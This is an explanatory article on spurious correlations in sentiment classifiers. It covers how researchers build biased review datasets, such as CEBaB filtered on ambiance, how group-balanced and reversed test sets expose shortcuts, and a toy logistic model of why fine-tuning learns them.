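# Spurious correlations in sentiment fine-tuning and how group-balanced accuracy measures them

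## Sentiment fine-tuning and what makes a correlation spurious

Sentiment classification is the task of predicting how favourable a writer is from a piece of text, usually a review. Some datasets use two labels, 0 for negative and 1 for positive, while others use a rating from 0 (worst) to 4 (best). Developers often build a sentiment classifier by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on labelled reviews. During fine-tuning, the model can learn a rule that has little to do with sentiment. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) illustrate this problem in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* with a classifier trained on positive reviews of burgers and salsa, labelled 1, and negative reviews of an airport and a business that stayed closed for months, labelled 0. The classifier then predicts 1 for a review that calls a Thai steak "overdressed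 and underwhelming".

No training review in the illustration mentions steak, but steak shares a topic, food, with the burgers and the salsa, and in the training data that topic came with praise. The example has another possible explanation, because the same review says the French dip looked delicious, which could by itself push a model towards a positive label. Researchers can rarely tell from a single wrong answer which rule a model used, so they have to compare many reviews that differ in topic and label. The result depends on which reviews they compare and how they average.

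### From language model to sentiment classifier

A language model is first pre-trained to predict words in a very large body of general text, and what it learns is stored in its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers. Full fine-tuning then adjusts all of these weights in small steps, each of which raises the probability that the model gives to the correct output for the training examples. For a sentiment model, the correct output is the label. Zhou and colleagues fully fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small model that assigns a probability to each label. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) instead trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights, to write the rating from 0 to 4 as its reply.

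Full fine-tuning of large models takes a lot of storage, since every new task produces a complete new set of weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which freezes the pre-trained weights and trains a small correction to them. It replaces a layer's d × k weight matrix W₀ with W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is far smaller than d or k. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did after pre-training. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, a full update would have about 151 million entries, while B and A together have about 98,000 when r is 4.

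Training fewer weights seems to reduce accuracy very little. Hu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a standard set of language tasks and got an average score of 89.0 with LoRA, which trained 0.8 million weights, and 88.9 when they trained all 355 million. However, two models can agree on ordinary test reviews while relying on different cues, and Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure. Zhou and colleagues saw similar patterns of bias in a fully fine-tuned DistilBERT and in Llama 2 7B trained with LoRA, but because both the model and the method changed, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of LoRA.

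### Groups and counterexamples

A feature is any property of the input that a model could use to predict the label, such as a word, the topic, or the length of the text. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but does not define the task and can fail elsewhere. A shortcut is a rule that a model has learned from such a link and uses to predict. A dataset can contain a spurious correlation without every model trained on it learning the shortcut.

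A concept, in this literature, is a topic that a review can mention in many different words, such as food, service or ambiance. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a group as a pair made of a label and a spurious attribute. With two labels, and a concept that is either present or absent, every review falls into one of four groups. For the food example they look like this:

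| | Review mentions food | Review does not mention food |
|---|---|---|
| Positive label | Praise for a burger (fits the correlation) | Praise for a hotel bed (breaks it) |
| Negative label | Complaint about a steak (breaks it) | Complaint about an airport (fits the correlation) |

A counterexample is a review that breaks the training correlation, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The groups a model fails on depend on the shortcut it has learned. A model that has learned "food means positive, no food means negative" fails on both the steak complaint and the hotel praise. If it has learned only "food means positive" and correctly classifies reviews that don't mention food, it fails only on the steak complaint. A model could easily learn a two-sided rule like the first from the training data that Wichers and colleagues used, because every review that mentions ambiance has a rating of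 3 or 4 and every other review has 0, 1 or 2, which leaves two of the four groups empty.

A scale with five ratings also needs a cutoff for "positive". Zhou and colleagues set it between 2 and 3, so a middling review counts as negative.

### Single words and whole topics

Much of the earlier work on text classifiers looked at cues of a single word or, more exactly, a single token, the unit of text that a model processes. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) trained a simple film-review classifier that gives each word a positive or negative coefficient. Words such as "enjoyable" and "masterpiece" had high positive coefficients, but so did "Spielberg", because many of Steven Spielberg's films get good reviews. "Seagal", the surname of an actor in martial-arts films, had a more negative coefficient than "failure".

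To separate genuine words from spurious ones, Wang and Culotta looked for pairs of sentences with nearly the same context but a different word in the slot. A sentence with "refreshing" and its match with "rare" had opposite labels. A sentence with "Spielberg" and its match with "Kevin" were both positive, which suggests that the director's name did not determine the label. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023) show that an ordinary noun can also become a spurious cue. Reviewers tend to put "performances" next to words like "stunning", so a classifier may read "lackluster performances" as praise.

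A concept-level cue can appear through many different words. In Amazon shoe reviews, Zhou and colleagues found that the tokens most strongly associated with size included "small", "sizing" and "9m", and those for colour included "camel", "taupe" and "teal". A list of suspicious words would catch a cue like "Spielberg" but miss most of the words tied to a concept. When Zhou and colleagues masked the ten most strongly associated words for each concept in the training data, the bias shrank in most cases but did not disappear. Ten words cover little of a concept as broad as food, so the test shows that the shortcut extends beyond a handful of words, but not how far.

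The word list for style in the same shoe reviews contains "stylish" and "frumpy". Both words refer to style and express an opinion of it, so a concept like style is awkward to treat as irrelevant to sentiment.

### Ambiance as a topic and as an opinion

Diners care about a restaurant's ambiance, and Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) measured how much in *CEBaB*. They started with 2,299 reviews from the restaurant website OpenTable and asked crowdworkers to rewrite them so that only one aspect of the meal changed: food, service, ambiance or noise. Five workers then rated each version from one to five stars. Changing a negative opinion of the ambiance to a positive one raised the rating by 0.93 stars on average, about half the effect of the same change for food (1.84 stars).

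Other workers removed the opinion about ambiance altogether. Removing a complaint raised the rating by an average of 0.91 stars, and removing praise lowered it by an average of 0.50. (These averages come from different sets of edited reviews, so they do not add up to 0.93.) An opinion about ambiance is therefore evidence of sentiment, but a mention of ambiance alone is not, because it does not consistently go with a higher or lower rating.

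The counts in *CEBaB* support the same conclusion, though more weakly. In its texts, 2,928 are positive about ambiance and 2,597 are negative. Weighting the two removal effects by those counts gives a very rough estimate that texts mentioning ambiance are rated 0.16 stars lower than texts that don't. Much of this balance between positive and negative comes from the editing, in which workers were instructed to write praise and complaints, and ordinary reviews could easily be more lopsided.

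Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer a more exact way to draw the distinction. They use two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity concerns examples that have both the feature and the label. It is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The probability of sufficiency concerns examples that have neither. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

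They define the spuriousness of a feature as one minus its probability of sufficiency. The film title "Titanic" is irrelevant to sentiment, so its probabilities of sufficiency and necessity are both about zero. The word "not" has low sufficiency because it doesn't determine a sentence's sentiment by itself, but it often has high necessity because ignoring it can lead to the wrong judgment.

An opinion about ambiance is more like "not", while a mere mention of the topic is more like "Titanic". A repair that made a model ignore everything about ambiance would therefore throw away real evidence. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance. A sound sentiment model should pass both kinds of test that *Causal Inference in Natural Language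 Processing* (2021) describes. In an invariance test, the researcher changes something that should not matter, such as adding a neutral remark about the decor, and the prediction should stay the same. In a sensitivity test, the researcher makes a small change that flips the true label, and the prediction should flip too.

### What "spurious" means

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither variable causes the other and the link comes from coincidence or from a third variable that drives both. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, examined what made a correlation spurious in each of 287 papers. In 44% of them, it was that the correlation fails to generalise to new data, and in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task. Only 12 papers, or 4%, relied on a causal definition.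 A paper could fall into several categories. Some authors combine the causal and generalisation criteria. For example, Chew and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one that neither affects the label causally nor holds in future data.

A correlation can be spurious on one of the two main accounts, no causation and no stability, but not on the other. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight. The phase of the moon drives both the range of the tide and the brightness of the night. Changing the tide would not alter the light, so the correlation is spurious on the causal account. But it holds steadily in nature, so it is not spurious on the stability account, and a model that predicted tides from moonlight might do reasonably well.

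The stability account is also incomplete, because no correlation survives every conceivable change in the data. Calling a correlation unstable is meaningful only relative to a range of settings, which Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify. The causal account is no clearer for reviews, because the direction of causation can vary. The writer may have had a rating in mind and chosen words to match, in which case the label caused the text, or an annotator may have read the text and then assigned the label.

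In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a much stricter view than either account. They argue that in tasks that require understanding language, no single feature should carry any information about the label, so every correlation between one word and a label is spurious, even for "amazing" in film reviews. A competent reader knows that the word can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and judges the words in combination. They acknowledge that the argument depends on the goal. Someone who only wants accurate ratings of film reviews has good reason to use "amazing".

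Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects to treating all such correlations alike. In the sentence "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" might correlate with positive labels because the reviewers like pizza. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

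He makes the point precise with a toy grammar that generates sentences about pizza and sushi. A parameter α sets how strongly pizza goes with praise. The share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + α)/2, so α = 0.8 makes 90% of them positive. The topic then predicts the label very well, although changing a sentence's topic never changes its sentiment. A word can also affect the label without predicting it. If "was" and "wasn't" are equally common in positive and negative sentences, and so are "delicious" and "disappointing", none of these words predicts the label on its own, yet replacing any one of them with its opposite flips the label.

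So a table of word counts cannot by itself identify the harmful correlations. Eisenstein concludes that this requires knowledge of the task, for instance that a film's cast should not decide whether a review of it is favourable. He also suggests why the causal and stability accounts often agree. How often people praise pizza varies between populations, while the meaning of "delicious" hardly changes, so correlations without a causal basis tend to be the ones that fail to hold in a new population. The correlation between mentions of food and praise is spurious on both accounts, so experiments on it do not need to settle the dispute.

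### Spurious links in ordinary review data

These correlations occur in public sentiment datasets without anyone planting them. Zhou and colleagues examined three concepts in each of four datasets: Amazon shoe reviews, IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and *CEBaB*. In 10 of the 12 cases, a large share of the reviews that mentioned the concept had positive labels. The other two, size in the shoe reviews and service in the Yelp reviews, leaned negative.

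Not all ten of these correlations are strong. The researchers describe the labels as balanced for most of the concepts, and as clearly uneven for food on Yelp, music on IMDB and style in the shoe reviews. A concept correlates with positive sentiment only if reviews with it are more positive than reviews without it. A high positive share alone doesn't show this, since the whole dataset may be mostly positive.

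Ye and colleagues trace such imbalances to over-represented groups, small samples and random noise in data collection. More data reduces noise but doesn't correct a biased source, and Gardner and colleagues show why with a simple formula. Suppose that positive and negative examples containing some feature are equally common in the world, but the data collector rejects each negative one with probability r and draws again. The share of positive examples among those with the feature is then 1/(2 − r). If the collector rejects half of the negative food reviews, two thirds of the food reviews in the dataset will be positive, regardless of the dataset's size.

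## How biased training sets and their test sets are built

Most of the correlations that Zhou and colleagues found in ordinary reviews are weak, and an experimenter cannot adjust their strength. Researchers who study shortcuts therefore usually add a correlation of known strength to an existing dataset, often by discarding reviews that don't fit it. To do this, they need to know each review's rating and whether it mentions the chosen concept. Few sentiment datasets record which concepts a review mentions, but CEBaB does, and three of the experiments below start from it.

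### CEBaB

Abraham and colleagues expanded CEBaB's 2,299 original reviews, which cover 1,084 restaurants, to 15,089 texts by having crowdworkers edit one aspect at a time. In a toy example from the paper, the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" has four stars. Changing the decor to "lousy" lowers the rating to three, and so does removing the mention of decor.

Besides the star ratings, the dataset has a label for each aspect. Five workers marked the text as positive or negative about the aspect, or said they could not tell. A label or rating counts if at least three of the five chose it. By this standard, 99% of the edits gave the aspect its intended label, and 88% of the texts have an agreed star rating. Experimenters often renumber the stars from 0 to 4.

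The aspect labels record opinions rather than mentions. To get a mention label, researchers can count "positive" and "negative" as a mention and "can't tell" as none, but a purely neutral remark about the decor would then probably count as no mention. Similar sentences can also get different labels. Three of five workers judged "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" to be negative about ambiance, while three of five chose "can't tell" for "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" A filter based on these labels would treat only the first sentence as a review that mentions ambiance.

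Abraham and colleagues put all versions of a review in the same split so that no model is tested on a lightly edited copy of a training text. They also provide two training sets, one with 11,728 texts and a smaller one with 1,755 that includes only one version of each review. They provide the smaller set because a model trained on both a review and its edited versions could learn the effect of each aspect by comparing them. Zhou and colleagues used 7,350 CEBaB texts for training and 2,000 for testing. Since there are 2,299 original reviews, at least three quarters of these texts must be edited versions.

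### Filtering the reviews

The researcher first chooses a concept that leaves enough reviews in all four groups. In CEBaB, about 81% of the texts with an agreed food label express an opinion of the food, so reviews without the concept are scarce. For ambiance, the figure is 52%. Before filtering the reviews, the researcher marks whether the concept is present in each one, using the human labels in CEBaB or, for datasets without any, labels from a language model.

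Zhou and colleagues filter only the reviews that mention the concept, keeping those with the more common label. For ambiance in CEBaB, every remaining review that mentions the concept has a rating of 3 or 4, while reviews that don't mention it can have any rating. The training data then support the rule "ambiance means a high rating" but no rule for reviews that don't mention ambiance.

Wichers and colleagues filtered on both sides, so they also discarded the high-rated reviews that don't mention ambiance. Zhou and colleagues used a similar two-sided design in a separate experiment on prompts, in which the prompt contained eight labelled examples and the model's weights stayed fixed. Four examples had the concept and one particular label, and the other four had neither the concept nor that label. They expected the model to pick up two shortcuts, one from each half of the prompt.

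Wichers and colleagues also made the correlation easier to find by listing the concepts each review mentions below it, for example "food, service". A model trained on this data doesn't need to recognise that candlelight and loud wallpaper are both part of ambiance, because the word "ambiance" appears in the list. The concept-level cue becomes almost a single-word cue. They also trained models on a version with food as the concept and no list, which is harder and closer to ordinary reviews.

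### A worked example

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 reviews, 30% of which mention ambiance. A high rating (3 or 4) appears in 60% of the reviews that mention ambiance and 60% of those that don't, so the two are uncorrelated before filtering. The table shows how each way of filtering changes the counts. The last column gives the correlation coefficient between mentioning ambiance and having a high rating, which is 0 when there is no correlation and 1 when the reviews that mention ambiance are exactly the ones with high ratings.

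| Dataset | Ambiance, rated 3–4 | Ambiance, rated 0–2 | No ambiance, rated 3–4 | No ambiance, rated 0–2 | Total | High ratings | Mention ambiance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reviews | 1,800 | 1,200 | 4,200 | 2,800 | 10,000 | 60% | 30% | 0 |
| One-sided filter | 1,800 | 0 | 4,200 | 2,800 | 8,800 | 68% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Two-sided filter | 1,800 | 0 | 0 | 2,800 | 4,600 | 39% | 39% | 1 |
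| Partial correlation | 1,720 | 280 | 280 | 1,720 | 4,000 | 50% | 50% | 0.72 |
| Control for the two-sided set | 704 | 1,096 | 1,096 | 1,704 | 4,600 | 39% | 39% | 0 |

If a, b, c and d are the four counts in the order of the columns, the coefficient is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

The one-sided filter leaves no counterexamples among the ambiance reviews, but the coefficient is only 0.35 because most reviews in the dataset don't mention ambiance, and most of those also have high ratings. A coefficient alone is therefore a poor guide to how strongly the data support a shortcut. The counts for all four groups are much more informative, and checking them is necessary after any filter.

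The two-sided filter also discards more than half of the reviews and cuts the share of high ratings from 60% to 39%. For reasons unrelated to ambiance, a model trained on the remaining reviews may lean towards low ratings because they are more common, and it may be less accurate because it had less data. The one-sided filter has a milder version of the same problem, but it raises the share of high ratings.

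Filtering by rating probably also changes what the reviews say about ambiance. Complaints about ambiance tend to lower the rating, so removing low-rated reviews that mention ambiance will remove a large share of the complaints and leave mostly praise. The model then has few training examples that help it distinguish mentioning ambiance from praising it, and praise is legitimate evidence of a high rating.

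### Control sets

To isolate the effect of the correlation, the researcher trains a second model on a control set that lacks it but is otherwise as similar as possible. The last row of the table describes such a set. It matches the two-sided set in size, number of high ratings and number of ambiance reviews. The only difference is that 39% of its reviews have a high rating whether or not they mention ambiance.

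A matching control isn't always available. For the one-sided set in the table, the control would need about 4,770 high-rated reviews without ambiance, but the full dataset has only 4,200, so the researcher would have to shrink both sets by about 12%.

Published experiments are often less controlled than this. Zhou and colleagues compare a model trained on the filtered data with one trained on the full original dataset, so the difference between the two also reflects less data and a different mix of labels. Wichers and colleagues train a comparison model on data without the correlation but do not report that dataset's size. Neither choice makes the findings wrong, but part of any drop in accuracy could come from something other than the model learning a shortcut.

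### Leaving some counterexamples in

Real datasets rarely contain a perfect correlation, so some researchers keep a few of the reviews that break it. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, built CEBaB-Spurious this way. They started from the set of 1,755 reviews and gave each review a food-mention label of 1 if the workers had judged it positive or negative about food, and 0 otherwise. They subsampled the reviews until the correlation between food mention and the rating was 0.72. A simple word-count classifier that scored 0.85 on the original data scored 0.64 on this version.

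The fourth row of the table gives an example of a correlation of 0.72. If half of the reviews mention the concept and half have high ratings, 86% of the reviews fit the correlation and 14% break it. This is a strong correlation, but a model that predicts ratings from the concept alone gets about one training example in seven wrong, so learning a better predictor would still reduce its training errors.

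Feder and colleagues count three-star reviews as positive, whereas Zhou and colleagues, who number that rating 2, count them as negative. So a three-star review that mentions food fits the correlation in one experiment and is a counterexample in the other.

### Adding a cue to the text

A researcher can insert an artificial cue into reviews instead of discarding some of them. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with Amazon and Yelp reviews in *Causal Fine-Tuning under Latent Confounded Shift*. In one experiment, the cue was a pattern in very common words such as "and" and "the". In another, they added strings like "amazon.xxx" or "yelp.yyy" to imitate data in which a review's source predicts its label. The cue agreed with the label 90% of the time.

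Injection gives the researcher much better control than filtering. Yu and colleagues sampled 5,000 reviews for each of the two labels, and adding a cue changed neither the number of reviews nor the balance of labels. They also didn't need concept labels. A string like "amazon.xxx" expresses no opinion, so the model has no good reason to use it, whereas one could fairly argue that the model is right to use ambiance.

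Inserted strings are less realistic than topics that occur naturally in reviews. An inserted string looks the same every time, whereas reviewers can mention ambiance in hundreds of ways, so a model may learn the string much faster than a concept. A result from injection shows that fine-tuning can pick up a cue of a given strength, but it is weaker evidence that the model would do the same with a topic. Yu and colleagues present their tests as a way to isolate one mechanism rather than to cover the range of real changes in data.

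They held back 20% of the training data for validation, which left 8,000 reviews for training, about 800 of them counterexamples. They then kept the version of each model that did best on the validation reviews. Those reviews come from the same 90% data, so a model that relies on the cue also does well on them. Choosing a model this way therefore does little to exclude models that rely on shortcuts, but a developer who didn't know about the cue would do the same.

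### Changing the labels

The last method changes the labels but not the text. In *Measures of Information Reflect Memorization Patterns*, Bansal, Pruthi and Belinkov (2022) tested whether a network's internal activity reveals that it has learned a shortcut. They selected IMDB film reviews that contain either a positive adjective such as "great" or a negative one such as "awful", but not both, and labelled each review according to its adjective. A parameter, α, sets the share of training examples that follow this rule.

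This makes the strength of the correlation easy to control, but it also changes the task. For example, a review that calls the trailer great and the film a waste of an evening gets a positive label. When α is 1, the adjective alone determines the training label, so a model that ignores the rest of the review can still label every training example correctly. With filtering and injection, every label still matches what the writer meant, so a model that interprets the whole review correctly can get every label right.

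Altering labels can also lead a model to memorise reviews. Bansal and colleagues point out that networks memorise individual examples, for instance when some of the labels are wrong. If a model has already learned to recognise praise, the new labels can conflict with what it has learned, and it may memorise the relabelled reviews one by one. A fall in accuracy could then come from this memorisation or from learning the spurious correlation.

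### Why a perfect correlation leaves the task ambiguous

Suppose a researcher applies the two-sided filter and reduces the ratings to "high" and "low". Every ambiance review is now high and every other review is low. A model could label every training example correctly by either judging the sentiment or checking for ambiance, so the training data contain no evidence about which rule the researcher wanted. Adding more reviews from the same filter would not help, since the two rules agree on those as well.

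In this situation it is a little unfair to call the second model mistaken, because it solved the task it was given. The researcher knows which rule is intended, but the training labels don't contain that information, so the model can get it only from pre-training or the wording of the prompt. In the data of Wichers and colleagues, for example, the prompt is a request for the review's sentiment, which gives a chat model a good deal of information about the intended rule.

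The one-sided filter leaves less of the model's behavior undetermined. Reviews that don't mention ambiance have both high and low ratings, so the model must learn to judge sentiment to fit them. But it could fit the reviews that do mention ambiance either by judging their sentiment or by giving them all a high rating. With a partial correlation or an injected cue, the counterexamples remove this ambiguity in principle, because only a model that judges sentiment can fit all of the data. In practice, a few hundred counterexamples may have little influence on training.

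When ratings run from 0 to 4, ambiance predicts only whether a rating is high (3 or 4) or low (0, 1 or 2), even after a two-sided filter. The model must still read the review to choose the exact rating. Suppose that in the two-sided set from the table, ratings 3 and 4 are equally common, and so are 0, 1 and 2. A rule based only on ambiance is then right for half of the high-rated reviews and a third of the low-rated ones, or about 40% overall. That is twice the 20% expected from guessing among five ratings, but the model can still improve much more by reading the review.

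A model can still combine the two by using ambiance to choose the half of the scale and the wording to choose the rating within it. For instance, it could give a 4 to an enthusiastic ambiance review and a 3 to a lukewarm one. This combined rule can fit the training data perfectly, and so can a rule based on wording alone. The two rules differ on a furious review of a restaurant's decor, which the combined rule would presumably give a 3, the lowest rating it allows for ambiance. High training accuracy on a five-point scale therefore shows that the model uses the wording of the reviews, but not that it ignores the concept.

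### Aligned, balanced and reversed test sets

Researchers need test data to separate these rules because the training data cannot. They build test sets in the same ways as training sets but vary how the concept relates to the label.

In an aligned test set, the training correlation still holds. Accuracy on this set estimates how well the model will do on future reviews that resemble the training data. But a model that relies on a shortcut can score as well as one that doesn't, or better. A random split of a biased dataset produces an aligned test set, so a developer can miss the shortcut.

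In a balanced test set, the concept carries no information about the label. Zhou and colleagues make one by discarding test reviews until the labels are balanced both among reviews with the concept and among reviews without it. With two labels, a rule based only on the concept then does no better than chance. Accuracy on a balanced set therefore measures how well the model does when the concept can't help it predict the label.

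Feder and colleagues give a theoretical reason to care about this case. They consider every way the correlation between concept and label could change while everything else stays the same, and assume that the text contains all the relevant evidence in a form the concept does not affect. Under this assumption, the best classifier for balanced data has the same accuracy however the correlation changes, and no classifier has a higher worst-case accuracy across these changes. The assumption suits their main example, in which the concept is the writing style of the clinician who wrote a medical note. It suits ambiance less well, because an opinion of the ambiance is itself part of the evidence.

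A reversed test set flips the correlation found in the training set. Wichers and colleagues test their models on reviews in which ambiance goes with lower ratings. If the reversal is complete, the set contains only the two groups that a two-sided filter removed from training, and the combined rule from the previous section gets every review wrong. This test measures how badly a model fails when its shortcut misleads it. It is deliberately harsh, so the score does not predict ordinary performance.

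Yu and colleagues tested the same models on a range of test sets, from 90% agreement between cue and label down to 10%, each with 2,000 reviews per label. The table gives the results for ordinary fine-tuning of BERT, a small language model, with the inserted source strings. The scores are F1, which should be close to accuracy here because the two labels are equally common.

| Test reviews in which the cue fits the label | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
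|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that follows only the cue (accuracy) | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Fine-tuned BERT (F1) | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 37.8 |

On the aligned set, the fine-tuned model has almost the same accuracy as a rule that uses only the cue. It outperforms that rule as the cue becomes less reliable, so it has learned something about sentiment, but its accuracy still falls by more than 50 points between the aligned set and the set where the cue is least reliable.

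The scores fall almost exactly on a straight line because each is approximately a weighted average of the model's accuracy on reviews that fit the cue (A) and its accuracy on counterexamples (B). If a share q of a test set fits the cue, the model's accuracy on that set is qA + (1 − q)B. If we treat F1 as accuracy, the two end points give an A of about 98% and a B of about 31%. These values predict scores of 78.0, 64.6 and 51.2 for the three sets in between, all within 0.2 points of the measured scores.

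A low score on a reversed set can also come from a model that is bad at classifying sentiment. Wichers and colleagues therefore subtract accuracy on the reversed set from accuracy on the aligned set to measure how strongly an instruction makes a model rely on the shortcut. The difference is near zero for a model that is equally poor on both sets.

This difference isolates the effect of the shortcut only if the two sets are equally hard, which may not be true of filtered reviews. A low-rated review that mentions ambiance might mix praise and complaint more than one that only complains about the food, which would make it harder to classify even for a model with no shortcut. A model trained on the control set provides a baseline. If its accuracy also drops five points from the aligned set to the reversed set, five points of the biased model's drop are probably not due to the correlation.

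Labels in the test set need to be balanced as carefully as those in the training set. Suppose the researcher has 2,000 test reviews in the same proportions as the invented dataset: 360 high and 240 low with ambiance, and 840 high and 560 low without it. Keeping all the counterexamples, which are the 240 low reviews with ambiance and the 840 high reviews without it, gives a reversed set of 1,080 reviews. Of these, 78% have high ratings, compared with 39% in the two-sided training set. A model that had only learned to expect low ratings would do badly on this test and appear to rely on a shortcut.

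Cutting every group to 240 reviews removes that problem. The aligned and reversed sets then have 480 reviews each and the balanced set has 960, all with equal numbers of high and low ratings. However, the accuracy estimates are less precise because the rarest group limits the size of every test set. The standard error for a group of 240 reviews is about 3 points when accuracy is around 70%, so a difference of two or three points between models could easily be due to chance.

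## How fine-tuning turns a correlation into a shortcut

Each step of fine-tuning reduces the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the labels. For a model with only two inputs, we can work out by hand why these steps favour a concept that correlates with the label, and by how much.

### A model with two features

Let the label y be +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The feature s is a sentiment cue, for instance whether the main adjective is favourable, and the feature c is whether the review mentions the concept. Both features are also +1 or −1. The model computes a score

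f = u·s + v·c

and predicts a positive label if f is above zero. In logistic regression, the probability of a positive label is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the loss on a review is log(1 + e^(−yf)).

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to how quickly the change would reduce the average loss. For u, this pull is the average over all training reviews of

y·s × (the probability that the model gives to the wrong label).

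When both weights are zero, that probability is one half for every review, so the pull on u is half the average of y·s. The product y·s is +1 when the cue agrees with the label and −1 when it doesn't, so if they agree in a fraction p of the reviews, the average is 2p − 1. This average equals the cue's correlation with the label when the two labels are equally common and the two cue values are too.

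A sentiment cue that agrees with the label 85% of the time gets 0.70, and a concept that always agrees gets 1.0, so after the first step the concept's weight v is larger than the cue's weight u. On a complaint that mentions the concept, s is −1 and c is +1, so the score is v − u, which is positive, and the model predicts a positive label. Further training widens the gap because the two weights increase equally on the 85% of reviews where the cue is right, but u decreases and v increases on the other 15%.

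If the concept sometimes disagrees with the label, the weights settle at finite values. When s and c are independent among reviews with the same label, the best weight for each is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Feature | Agrees with the label | Correlation, 2p − 1 | Best weight, ln(p/(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment cue | 85% | 0.70 | 1.73 |
| Concept | 80% | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| Concept | 90% | 0.80 | 2.20 |
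| Concept | 100% | 1.00 | no limit |

The 90% concept outweighs the sentiment cue, so the model gets every counterexample wrong. The 80% concept is too weak to change the predicted label, but it still raises the probability that the model assigns to a complaint being positive, from 15% with the cue alone to 41%.

Real reviews contain more than one cue. Suppose two independent cues each match the label 85% of the time and the concept matches it 90% of the time. The cues outweigh the concept when they agree (3.47 against 2.20), and the concept decides when they conflict. This model is right on 98% of the reviews that fit the correlation and 72% of the counterexamples. Its accuracy on data like the training set is 95%, compared with 85% for a model that uses only the two cues. The shortcut is an improvement for anyone who cares only about such data. The example also suggests that the damage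 will be in reviews with mixed or weak sentiment.

### What the toy model leaves out

Suppose a pre-trained model already has the best weight for the sentiment cue, u = 1.73, and no weight for the concept. The pull on u is zero, while the pull on the weight of a concept that always agrees is 0.255, about half of what it would be if both weights started at zero. A model that can already judge sentiment will therefore pick up the shortcut more slowly, but at first only the concept's weight will change.

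Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, make a related argument about LoRA. They model the gradient of each training example as a task part plus a spurious part. The spurious part points the same way in every example, so it accumulates, and it is large because the model did not learn the link in pre-training. If the task is varied, the strongest direction in the LoRA correction will therefore lie close to the spurious one. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, which shifted its answers on unrelated political topics to the right. Blocking change along the strongest direction reduced the shift by more than half. The argument may not carry over to sentiment, because rating reviews is a narrow task whose own gradient may be just as consistent across examples.

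The toy model also treats the absence of the concept as evidence for a negative label, which suits a two-sided filter but not a one-sided filter. It assumes that the concept and the cue are independent given the label, although praise for a restaurant's ambiance counts as both. Because it only adds up each feature's contribution, it cannot learn that "not" reverses the meaning of the word after it.

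In the toy model, the concept is useful because the sentiment cue is unreliable, but a penalty on the weights can produce a shortcut even when the sentiment evidence is sufficient. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse linear regression in which the genuine feature determines the label, apart from random noise. With plenty of data and no penalty, the model learns almost no dependence on the spurious feature. A ridge penalty, which pulls all weights towards zero, increases this dependence because splitting weight between two correlated features keeps the squared weights small. They prove that the penalty giving the lowest loss on ordinary test data lies in a range where a stronger penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature. A developer who tunes the penalty on an aligned test set will therefore end up with a model that partly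 relies on the shortcut.

### Simplicity bias

So far, both features have been equally easy to use. When one is simpler, standard training tends to rely on it, even if the more complex one also fits the data. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. In one of its artificial datasets, a single cut along one coordinate separated the two classes, while each of the other coordinates needed four cuts. Any coordinate alone could predict the label perfectly, but the networks used only the simple one. Shuffling its values reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference.

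The bias persisted when Shah and colleagues added noise that limited the simple coordinate to 95% accuracy, while the complex ones could still give 100%. They found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, with the networks ignoring the photograph. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a spectral method to get networks to use the photograph in these images as well as the digit. The extreme form of the bias therefore seems to come from ordinary training, not from a limit on what the networks can learn.

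Simplicity can also compensate for a weaker correlation. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) analyse a simplified network and give each feature a strength, which reflects how easily the network picks it up. If a share α of the training examples fits the correlation, the network learns the spurious feature first when

(spurious strength) × (2α − 1) > (genuine strength).

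The factor 2α − 1 is the correlation from the toy model. It is 0.6 for a concept that agrees 80% of the time, so such a concept must be about 1.7 times as strong as the genuine feature to meet the condition. When the condition holds, the network's expected loss on counterexamples is above log 2, the loss from random guessing, for a period early in training.

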